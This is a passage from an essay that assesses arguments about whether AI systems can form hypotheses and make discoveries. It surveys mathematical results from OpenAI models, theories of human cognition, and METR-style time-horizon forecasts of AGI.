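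However, Bayes' rule doesn't explain where hypotheses and priors come from. A learner can apply the rule only to hypotheses it already has, and someone must first think of the hypothesis that control matters more than weight. The rule also doesn't explain why the Wrights paid attention to how birds turn. Felin and Holweg quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "things are not labeled evidence in nature". In the number game, too, Tenenbaum had to supply the hypotheses. This is an important omission in theories of human learning, but Felin and Holweg don't show that no program could generate hypotheses and priors. They allow that future AI systems might replicate the reasoning they now consider unique to people.

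The example of the Wrights therefore suggests that they differed from a 2024 chatbot in the hypotheses they could think of and in their ability to experiment. The causal hierarchy theorem already implies that experiments matter. No one has shown that either difference is one of kind rather than degree.

Rosco Hunter's *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024) makes a similar argument. Hunter asked the model Claude 3 Sonnet whether a table is conscious, and it answered no. When he told it to act as a creative scientist interested in unexpected phenomena, it speculated that a table might have some rudimentary awareness. He concluded that a prompt can give a model beliefs that go beyond the evidence. The example shows that a model can produce an unsupported claim, but the Wrights had to find one worth testing. Hunter's other reply is stronger. He agrees that a system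 that can't act can't learn anything new about its surroundings, but points out that an experiment is a sequence of actions, which a model can learn to predict the way it learns to predict words.

The 1633 example also oversimplifies prediction. A model that predicted the text of that period well would have to predict both what a follower of Copernicus would write and what a follower of Ptolemy would write. Which theory it endorsed in conversation would depend partly on its later training. Some of the text also contained evidence, such as Galileo's observation that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which Ptolemy's system can't explain. Researchers could test whether a model would give this observation more weight than a thousand textbooks.

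### Larson and inference to an explanation

The computer scientist Erik Larson made a related argument in his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. It relies on abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for inference to a new explanation. Someone notices a surprising fact, realises that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. If a street is wet on a dry morning, a burst pipe would explain it. Larson's argument is roughly this:

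1. Both science and everyday understanding require abduction.
2. Abduction is not a form of deduction, which draws out what a rule implies, or of induction, which generalises from examples. No combination of the two produces it.
3. AI systems either deduce, as rule-based programs do, or generalise from examples, as neural networks do.
4. So no known method leads to general intelligence.

*Learning How to Learn* makes the same contrast between deductive symbolic programs and inductive networks. But the third premise rests on a confusion between how engineers train a network and what the trained network does. Although training generalises from examples, it may produce a system that can propose explanations. When a language model reads an error message and suggests which line of a program caused the error, it proposes a hidden cause for a surprising fact, which is abduction in Peirce's sense.

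In 1958, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that Peirce's account doesn't show how anyone thinks of a hypothesis, because the hypothesis already appears in the premise that it would explain the surprising fact. Larson is right that nobody has a good theory of how people come up with hypotheses. But his conclusion also assumes that engineers can't train a system to do something they can't explain, and language models are evidence against that.

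One of Peirce's favourite examples also counts against the idea that new theories need new data. Johannes Kepler found that the best circular model of Mars's orbit disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by up to 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. He eventually explained the difference by proposing that the orbit was an ellipse. Tycho was dead by then and Kepler could not collect better measurements, so he made the discovery from existing data.

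### Machines that solve stated problems

Mathematics is the easiest place to check whether machines can make discoveries, because a proof needs no new observations. Mathematical problems can test whether a system can go beyond its training text, but not whether it could build equipment, such as a wind tunnel, to make new observations.

Claims that a model has made a new discovery need careful checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found solutions that were already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

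The later evidence is much stronger. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among $n$ points on a plane grows only slightly faster than $n$. Quanta Magazine reported that the solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that within days mathematicians solved other important problems with related techniques.

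Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more systematic test. From the 652 problems then open on his site, Bloom chose 68 that seemed hardest and most interesting. Models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

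In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, including problem 1 on Bloom's list. Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of $n$ such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and left 63 problems unsolved.

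None of the 68 problems had a known solution in August 2026, so a model trained before then can't have memorised one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and machines had solved 17 by 29 October, and that many of those solutions came in a single release from OpenAI.

### The October manuscripts

The release OpenAI published on 6 October contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of them came from one agent working from one prompt.

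Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims full solutions to about 234 problems, which is 63% of the 372 problems and 6% of all those it tried. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples. Most are general proofs, which are harder to explain as the result of searching through many cases.

Computers had checked complete Lean proofs for 42% of the main results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some papers are also very hard to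 read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a mathematician who tried to read one told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

A Lean check guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Epoch AI fixed its statements before any model began, and Bloom reviewed the ones that Epoch had formalised. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed the match for OpenAI's results. In September OpenAI had claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, but in October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI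 says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

OpenAI has since made larger claims. On 26 October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take, and a proof of the local smoothing conjecture about waves. *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (Dir.bg, 2026) reports that the company formalised both in Lean and released them for outside review. OpenAI also says a model proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, but outsiders can't yet judge this claim because the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it.

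Even if many of the unchecked proofs fail, the Erdős results contradict Felin and Holweg's statement that a language model "is not able to generate new knowledge or solve new problems". Felin and Holweg cited the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of that ability, and later models' scores on them also count against the statement. They could reply that they were describing systems that only predict text, whereas newer models also learn from having their answers checked and can test their proofs while working on them. That reply would defend their argument about predicting text, but not a general argument against machines that process data, because the newer models do that too.

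### Where the ideas came from

A correct proof may still depend on ideas that someone else had first. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from the model Astra. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, though OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. The results still have value, since human mathematicians also build on one another's work, but they are weaker evidence that the model can find a new approach.

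In the sharper dispute over Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the case as a question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. A full record of what the model received, and when, would help settle the dispute.

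### Choosing a problem

Felin and Holweg regard formulating a problem as a higher form of intelligence than solving one. Nearly all the mathematical cases are about solving. Erdős posed the questions, Bloom selected them, and a model tried to find proofs.

The October manuscripts may include some exceptions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked. Even if they are right, a model could generate thousands of questions and keep those it managed to answer, which is easier than recognising in advance which question is worth years of work. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would also help show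 how the questions were chosen.

The prominent mathematician Terence Tao expects that, for now, people in his field will still have to decide which results matter and what goals research should pursue (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*).

### Proposing a new theory

Machines have been finding laws in data for decades. Around 1980, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed BACON, a program that rediscovered Kepler's third law from the distances $D$ and periods $P$ of orbiting bodies. It used simple rules, such as to consider the ratio of two quantities that rise together and the product of two when one rises as the other falls. Since $D$ and $P$ rise together, it tried $D/P$. This falls as $D$ rises, so it multiplied them to get $D^2/P$. That rises as $D/P$ falls, so it multiplied those two and found that

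$$\frac{D^3}{P^2}$$

is the same for every planet.

BACON needed very little data and no built-in astronomy. But Simon and his colleagues had specified which two quantities to compare, and astronomers had taken a long time to work that out. The program also did not explain the regularity it found. Isaac Newton explained it by a force that acts between all bodies, a concept that was not among the measurements.

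None of the recent cases clearly goes as far as Newton did. The solution to the unit-distance problem comes closest, because it introduced a method that led to other results. But it answered a question Erdős had already asked, in terms that mathematicians already used. Felin and Holweg similarly argue that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, greatly sped up research, but that scientists had supplied the goal.

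This could mean that machines lack some ability people have, or only that companies have trained them mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A new theory may take years to prove useful, so it is a poor source of rewards for training.

### Models trained on text from the past

Researchers could test these explanations by training a model only on text from before a certain date and checking whether it can make discoveries that people made later. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did this on a small scale. They trained a simple network on summaries of research papers, so that words used in similar contexts received similar lists of numbers. The word "thermoelectric" describes materials that turn heat into electricity. The team looked for materials whose lists resembled that word's but which no paper had yet connected with it.

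The team repeated this with 18 different cut-off years. Within five years, researchers were on average eight times as likely to study the thermoelectric properties of one of the network's top 50 candidates as those of a randomly chosen material. The existing papers therefore contained hints of later work that nobody had yet followed up. However, this result measures whether researchers studied the materials, not whether the materials worked well, and people had already defined the purpose for which the network chose candidates.

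In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere announced Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter language models whose training texts end at dates from 1913 to 1946. They built the models mainly to study how people of those periods thought, not to test whether the models could make discoveries.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. He would train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Success would refute the claim that learning from existing text can never lead to a new theory. But it would be less impressive than it sounds, because in 1907 Einstein had already published one of the theory's central ideas, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects.

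Knowledge of later discoveries could also spoil the test. A modern introduction to an old book might reveal the answer. A prompt that asks about gravity and the geometry of space already gives the model part of Einstein's idea. If the researchers read ten thousand answers and pick the one that resembles relativity, they have made the judgement that they wanted the model to make. They would need to have the model rank its own theories before they compare any of them with history, and to report how many wrong theories it presented confidently.

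A failure by Ranke-4B would be hard to interpret because it was trained on only about 80 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 was trained on roughly 190 times as much text, and modern models with as little training as Ranke-4B are poor at physics. Critics could attribute the failure to prediction as a method, and supporters of the scaling claim could attribute it to the shortage of old books.

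## What a fuller theory of human intelligence would have to explain

A failure by Ranke-4B would settle little, because neither side has a theory that predicts what such a model should be able to discover. Allen Newell saw a similar problem in psychology. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), he complained that a set of experimental papers he admired didn't add up to a science of the mind.

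Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had studied, such as the Moon illusion, and 24 oppositions they used to explain them, such as nature versus nurture. They treated research as a game of twenty questions, using each experiment to choose between two answers, but he thought they hardly ever settled a question. For example, people who hear a different list in each ear find it easier to report one whole list and then the other than to report the items in pairs. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers on this over 18 years, and a journal had just published another explanation.

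One reason, Newell argued, is that people can do the same task by different methods, and an average over the methods may describe none of them. Suppose ten people each learn an answer suddenly, one on the first trial, another on the second, and so on. Their average score rises by ten percentage points per trial, as if everyone had learned gradually. Psychologists had also left out what he called the control structure, which determines what the mind does next. Someone who knows that a computer can add, compare and store numbers still can't tell what it will do without seeing the program.

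Newell suggested building models complete enough to do a whole task, studying one complex activity from every side, or writing a single program for many tasks. Donald Dansereau's 1969 model of mental multiplication came close to what Newell wanted. It predicted how people would do problems such as 17 × 638 in their heads. Dansereau had measured the time for each mental step in separate experiments, so he couldn't adjust those times to fit the results. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), Newell worked on Soar, a single program for all mental tasks, until he died in 1992.

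### Six requirements

The evidence from children, brains, models and discoveries suggests what a complete theory would have to cover:

- It should explain how people learn so much from few examples, including where they get the priors that make this possible.
- It should explain how people work out what their actions will cause, and how they choose which experiments to try.
- It should explain where goals and hypotheses come from.
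- It should explain how people go on learning for decades without losing most of their old skills.
- It should explain which abilities depend on having a body and on living among other people.
- It should explain how the activity of neurons produces all this behaviour.

A forecaster who cares only about what machines can do might drop the requirement about neurons, but the other requirements all concern performance, at least in part.

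### Model-building from a few ingredients

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts pattern recognition, which aims at prediction, with building models of the world. People use such models to explain what they see, imagine what could have happened and plan. The paper proposes that children start with intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects persist, and intuitive psychology, such as the expectation that other people have goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can infer which objects are good and which are dangerous without touching them.

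Children then extend these models by looking for causes, combining familiar parts into new concepts, and using what they learned on earlier tasks to learn later ones faster. In 2015 Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published a program that does some of this for handwriting. It represents a letter as a short set of instructions for drawing it, and learns from known alphabets which strokes and combinations are common. Given one example of an unfamiliar letter, it infers how someone probably drew it, then looks for the same letter among 20 candidates. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people.

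The program accounts well for learning from little data, but only for letters, and its designers built in the assumption that letters consist of pen strokes. The larger proposal also does not fully rule out the pattern-extraction view, because Lake and colleagues count any ability that appears early as a starting ingredient, whether infants are born with it or learn it.

### Planning with a world model

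LeCun published a design for an autonomous machine in 2022. One module turns what the machine perceives into a list of numbers $s_0$. A world model predicts how each action $a_t$ would change that list, and a cost module rates how undesirable the result is. The machine then searches for the actions that lead to the lowest cost:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} C(s_T), \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(s_t, a_t).$$

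The world model predicts these lists rather than the image itself, so it can ignore details that don't matter for the plan. But a network that turned every image into the same list would make perfect predictions and learn nothing, so engineers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

In 2025 Meta tested part of the design with V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, it used a robot arm to move a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. The researchers supplied photographs of the goal and of the steps on the way. A million hours is about 170 years of waking life, so the small amount of robot data doesn't show that the system as a whole learns efficiently.

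LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company based on world models. In March 2026 he and colleagues described LeWorldModel, which has only about 15 million parameters and learns directly from images. It did well on simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position. These results support the claim that a machine can plan by predicting abstract states. They provide little evidence about goals, because somebody still has to specify the built-in objectives in LeCun's design.

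### Innate rewards that steer learning

Byrnes and Marblestone focus on where those costs come from. Byrnes estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch during life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that steer this learning by producing rewards and reflexes.

Genes can't specify a reward for something like being admired, because the neurons that will represent admiration acquire that role only after birth. Byrnes and Marblestone propose that innate circuits respond to crude signals, and parts of the learning system learn to predict those responses. For example, an innate circuit might make a child flinch at anything small that scuttles. The learning system comes to predict the flinch from whatever the child knows about spiders. Years later, the words "there's a spider on your back" can produce fear,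 although no innate circuit can process their meaning.

A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge fits this account. Rats learned that a lever appeared just before a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they kept away from it. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made them crave salt for the first time in their lives. The rats immediately approached and nibbled the lever, even though they had not tasted salt again. They had learned what the lever predicted, and an innate signal about the state of the body determined whether they wanted it.

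Byrnes's proposal explains the origin of goals better than the others do. It explains less about thinking, because it assumes a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm in the cortex without describing one. Its account of learning is close to the pattern-extraction view, with innate rewards added. Byrnes has only tentative ideas about which circuits produce the social rewards that matter so much in human life.

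### Active inference

Friston and his colleagues have extended predictive processing from perception to planning, in a theory they call active inference. An agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big[q(z \mid o)\,\|\,q(z)\big]\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o)\big].$$

Here $o$ is an outcome the plan might lead to, $q(z)$ is what the agent believes about the hidden state of the world, and $q(z \mid o)$ is what it would believe after seeing $o$. The first term rewards plans that would teach the agent something. The second rewards outcomes the agent prefers, which the theory represents as those with a high $p(o)$.

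Suppose a rat knows that food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that a sign shows which. Reading the sign would make the rat certain, which is worth $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, in the first term. The rat therefore has a reason to read the sign even though the sign itself provides no food. A second look would be worth nothing, so the theory also explains why the rat stops looking.

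In 2025 the company VERSES, where Friston worked, tested a program named AXIOM on ten simple games. It learned each game in 10,000 steps and generally matched or beat two strong reinforcement-learning programs. But the company had designed the games, and AXIOM had a built-in assumption that scenes consist of moving objects. Active inference gives a clear account of why an agent would experiment, but someone has to supply the agent's preferences and the kinds of hidden state it can consider.

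| | Lake and colleagues | LeCun | Byrnes and Marblestone | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from little data | Yes, in narrow domains | Partly, after a million hours of video | Partly, with no stated algorithm | Partly, in simple games |
| Causes and experiments | Causes, but not the choice of experiments | Effects of actions | Assumes a learned world model | Yes, in small models |
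| Goals and hypotheses | Some hypotheses, no goals | Leaves both to designers | Goals, but not hypotheses | Takes both as given |
| Continual learning | Partly, since new concepts build on old ones | Not demonstrated | Assumed, not explained | Only in small models |
| Body and other people | People's goals | Control of a robot | Both, but social rewards only in outline | Action, but little about other people |
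| From neurons to behaviour | No | No | Brain regions, few detailed circuits | Proposed signals, tested mainly in perception |

The proposals are partly compatible. Byrnes's innate rewards could fill LeCun's cost module, and Lake's ingredients could provide the hidden states for active inference. But even a combination that covered every row might not be a good theory. Newell later listed what a theory of the mind must cover, and other researchers turned his lists into a graded "Newell Test". Taatgen, in *Poppering the Newell test*, objects that such a test scores theories on coverage when it should score them on how well they exclude false predictions. This objection applies most strongly to active inference because, like predictive processing, it lets a theorist assume whatever expectations fit the behaviour.

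### The same output or the same process

A machine might behave like a person without matching any theory of how people think. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that such a machine would lack something essential. They think intelligence consists of attempting, failing and revising, and that finished work, such as a proof or painting, is only a trace of that activity. Language models learn mostly from finished work.

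The paper calls two systems weakly equivalent if their outputs match. Its "hard" equivalence also requires the same algorithm and basic operations, which is too much to ask of a brain and a computer. The paper proposes a standard in between, "strong" equivalence, which requires the same seven features of process. A solver should:

- make and revise many attempts;
- return to a problem over time;
- tolerate uncertainty;
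- respond to its material;
- judge which problems are worth solving;
- answer other people's objections;
- change as a result of the work.

Richardson and colleagues judged nine kinds of AI agent by these features. They found that most agents make and revise attempts, but none decides for itself what problem to solve. When a test fails, a coding agent changes its plan but not its understanding of the task.

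One proposal is to use process audits that examiners could give to both people and machines. An examiner might pose a question that lacks the information needed to answer it, add new information partway through a task, or dispute the solver's answer to see whether it considers the objection or gives in. In a fourth test, the examiner gives the solver a similar problem in a later session, without its stored record of the first session, and checks whether it still benefits from what it learned. A solver could score higher on process than another solver that gave a better answer.

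The paper reports no audit results, but it cites a related study in which Milena Rmus and colleagues gave people and AI agents 30 cognitive tasks. They found that measures of process could distinguish the people from the agents even where both performed equally well. Training a model on those measures made it more humanlike on the same tasks but barely more so on new ones.

A functionalist can object that the seven features describe how people happen to solve problems, and that a machine could have the same mental states without going through drafts and failures. Lake and colleagues quote a textbook's version of this idea, that artificial flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds. (The Wrights did study birds, but their aeroplane didn't flap its wings.)

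*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) replies that a definition based on performance gives researchers no guidance about what to build. It points out that even the *Nature* commentary by Chen and his colleagues had no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. This is a reasonable complaint about research strategy, but it doesn't refute the functionalist, and companies have improved their models for years without such an account.

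The audits also measure behaviour, so a company could train a model to pass them. Richardson and colleagues would then have to accept the model or look inside it for a difference. They already credit a slime mould with a form of memory because it avoids its own slime trails, but they don't credit an AI agent with returning to a problem over time if it relies on notes that it reads back. It is unclear why a trail outside the mould's body should count as part of its process when the agent's notes don't count as part of the agent's.

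Process matters more clearly when it affects what a solver can do later. Richardson and colleagues cite a field experiment in which secondary-school students with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more practice problems than their classmates. When the tool was no longer available, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it, so they had learned less despite their better practice results. A functionalist can accept this reason for studying process, because it concerns later performance.

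### Measuring abilities without explaining them

Newell suggested having a single program take a standard intelligence test, as a way to make psychologists build a complete model of the mind. Hendrycks and colleagues also use such tests in their definition of AGI, but they let a system score points by any mechanism. They test ten abilities, worth ten points each, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing more than a century of human test results.

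| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is more useful than the total, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average hides the weakest ability, which may limit everything else. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out smell, touch and movement because they want to measure only the mind. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) includes these among the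 16 broad abilities it sets out from the human theory.

A profile like this doesn't reveal what produces the abilities, even in people. Psychologists find the broad abilities by factor analysis, which groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. Charles Spearman would have explained this by one general ability that accounts for half of the variation in each test. In 1916 his critic Godfrey Thomson showed that no general ability is necessary. If the mind has 100 independent small abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them, two tests will share about 25, and their correlation will be

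$$\frac{25}{50} = 0.5.$$

Scores alone are not enough to distinguish these two kinds of mind, and inferring a mechanism from a machine's scores is even riskier. A person who gets full marks in mathematics must have a working long-term memory, because nobody could learn algebra without one. But GPT-5 was able to get full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage, because training had fixed its mathematical knowledge in its parameters before anyone used it.

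Developers can also raise a score by compensating for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies give models very long inputs because the models can't store new memories, and search tools because their recall is unreliable. They expect long inputs to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. A forecaster who assumed that a better score meant better memory would expect too much of the model on such tasks.

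### What a forecaster would need

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest measuring how generally a system performs, without assuming an underlying trait called intelligence. They plot its average success $\psi(h)$ on tasks of each difficulty $h$. One system might solve all of the easier half of a set of tasks, and another half the tasks at every level. Both score 50% overall, but only the curves show that the second system fails half of the easy tasks.

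Dhar and colleagues then reduce the curve to a single number for generality, which is higher when success is spread over a narrower range of difficulty. This number would mislead a forecaster because, by their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond it is about 11 times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. A better measure would be the difficulty at which success falls to 50%, compared with the level people reach.

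That provides a measurable quantity and a threshold, but not a reason to expect progress towards the threshold to continue. A theory could provide one by identifying what limits performance. Suppose, for example, that LeCun is right and machines fall short mainly because their world models are unreliable. If each predicted step is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, a whole plan of $n$ steps is correct with probability $p^n$. This falls to one half at

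$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

which is about 69 steps when $p$ is 99% and 693 when $p$ is 99.9%. A forecaster could measure $p$ every year and estimate when it would be high enough for the plans that a particular job requires, with some allowance for machines that notice their mistakes and plan again. The theory would also exclude something, as Taatgen wanted. If machines began to do the job reliably while $p$ was still far too low, the theory would be wrong.

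## How each view of the mind changes a forecast

Few forecasters have a theory of machines' limits that they could check year by year. Most who give dates for AGI extrapolate from what AI systems have already done or ask experts for their judgement, and they can do either without a view of how people think. But extrapolation assumes that the measured tasks represent the unmeasured ones and that the causes of past progress will persist. A forecaster's view of the mind affects how plausible those assumptions seem.

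### METR's time horizons

The best-known record comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's record "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

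For each model, METR fits the curve

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The 50% time horizon is the $t$ at which $p$ is one half. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. It measures how hard a task the model can do, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

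Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. More recent models fit a doubling every four months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take another 3.8 doublings. Models would get there in May 2027 if each doubling takes four months, and in April 2028 if each takes seven. They would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in July 2028 or May 2030, respectively.

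The starting point is uncertain too. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, which would take more than a year even at the faster pace. METR had few long tasks to test it on, since only 31 of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take people eight hours or longer. METR's progress report for February 2026 called the set "nearly saturated".

Cotra's own use of the trend shows that a forecast without a theory of the mind can also be wrong. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought that was much too low. Her 2020 estimate of algorithmic progress had also been too low.

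Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems with a curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with task length. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal units like degrees Celsius.

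This matters more to someone who treats METR's straight trend line as steady growth in intelligence than to someone who only wants to know when models will do month-long software tasks, because that target is already measured in hours. Beyond the task lengths METR has tested, difficulty could rise slowly, which would speed up the trend, or steeply, which would slow it down.

### Epoch's capabilities index

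Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. In Epoch AI's data to September 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. By this rule, the horizon had been doubling about 2.8 times a year, or about once every 4.3 months.

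This agrees well with METR's recent trend, but it isn't an independent check, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested. The index also has no score that means AGI, so a forecaster has to convert scores into another measure. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours.

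### Whether the measured tasks stand for the rest

METR denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean machines can do any job. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human testers were new to each project and so took longer than someone who knew it well. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score, and AI agents did worse on messier tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the lengths of the horizons differed greatly.

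Naam compares the trend with data on real work inside AI companies. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from how METR times people, since an expert in the relevant field might work up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times.

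If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, it would only delay the forecast by about 20 months, assuming one doubling every four months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the trend rate between June and October 2026.

The company's figures look better at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents in October therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks than agents in March had on the shorter ones, so the length of task they could handle at that level of success had at least roughly doubled in seven months. In METR's tests the 50% and 80% horizons grew at similar rates, but in real research reliability seems to be improving more slowly. A forecaster interested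 in jobs where mistakes are expensive should give more weight to Naam's figures.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. In one new task, models designed tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored the designs found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

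The November results are compatible with two explanations of this weakness, each based on a different view of the mind. If judgement is mostly pattern recognition, companies may lack good data and automatic checks for training it. If judgement depends on goals, experiments or years of learning in one place, more of the same kind of data won't be enough.

### Whether the causes of the trend will persist

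METR chose an exponential because it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But growth that later levels off looks the same at first. Suppose the horizon follows

$$h(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}} \approx L e^{-k t_0}\, e^{kt} \quad \text{when } t \text{ is well before } t_0,$$

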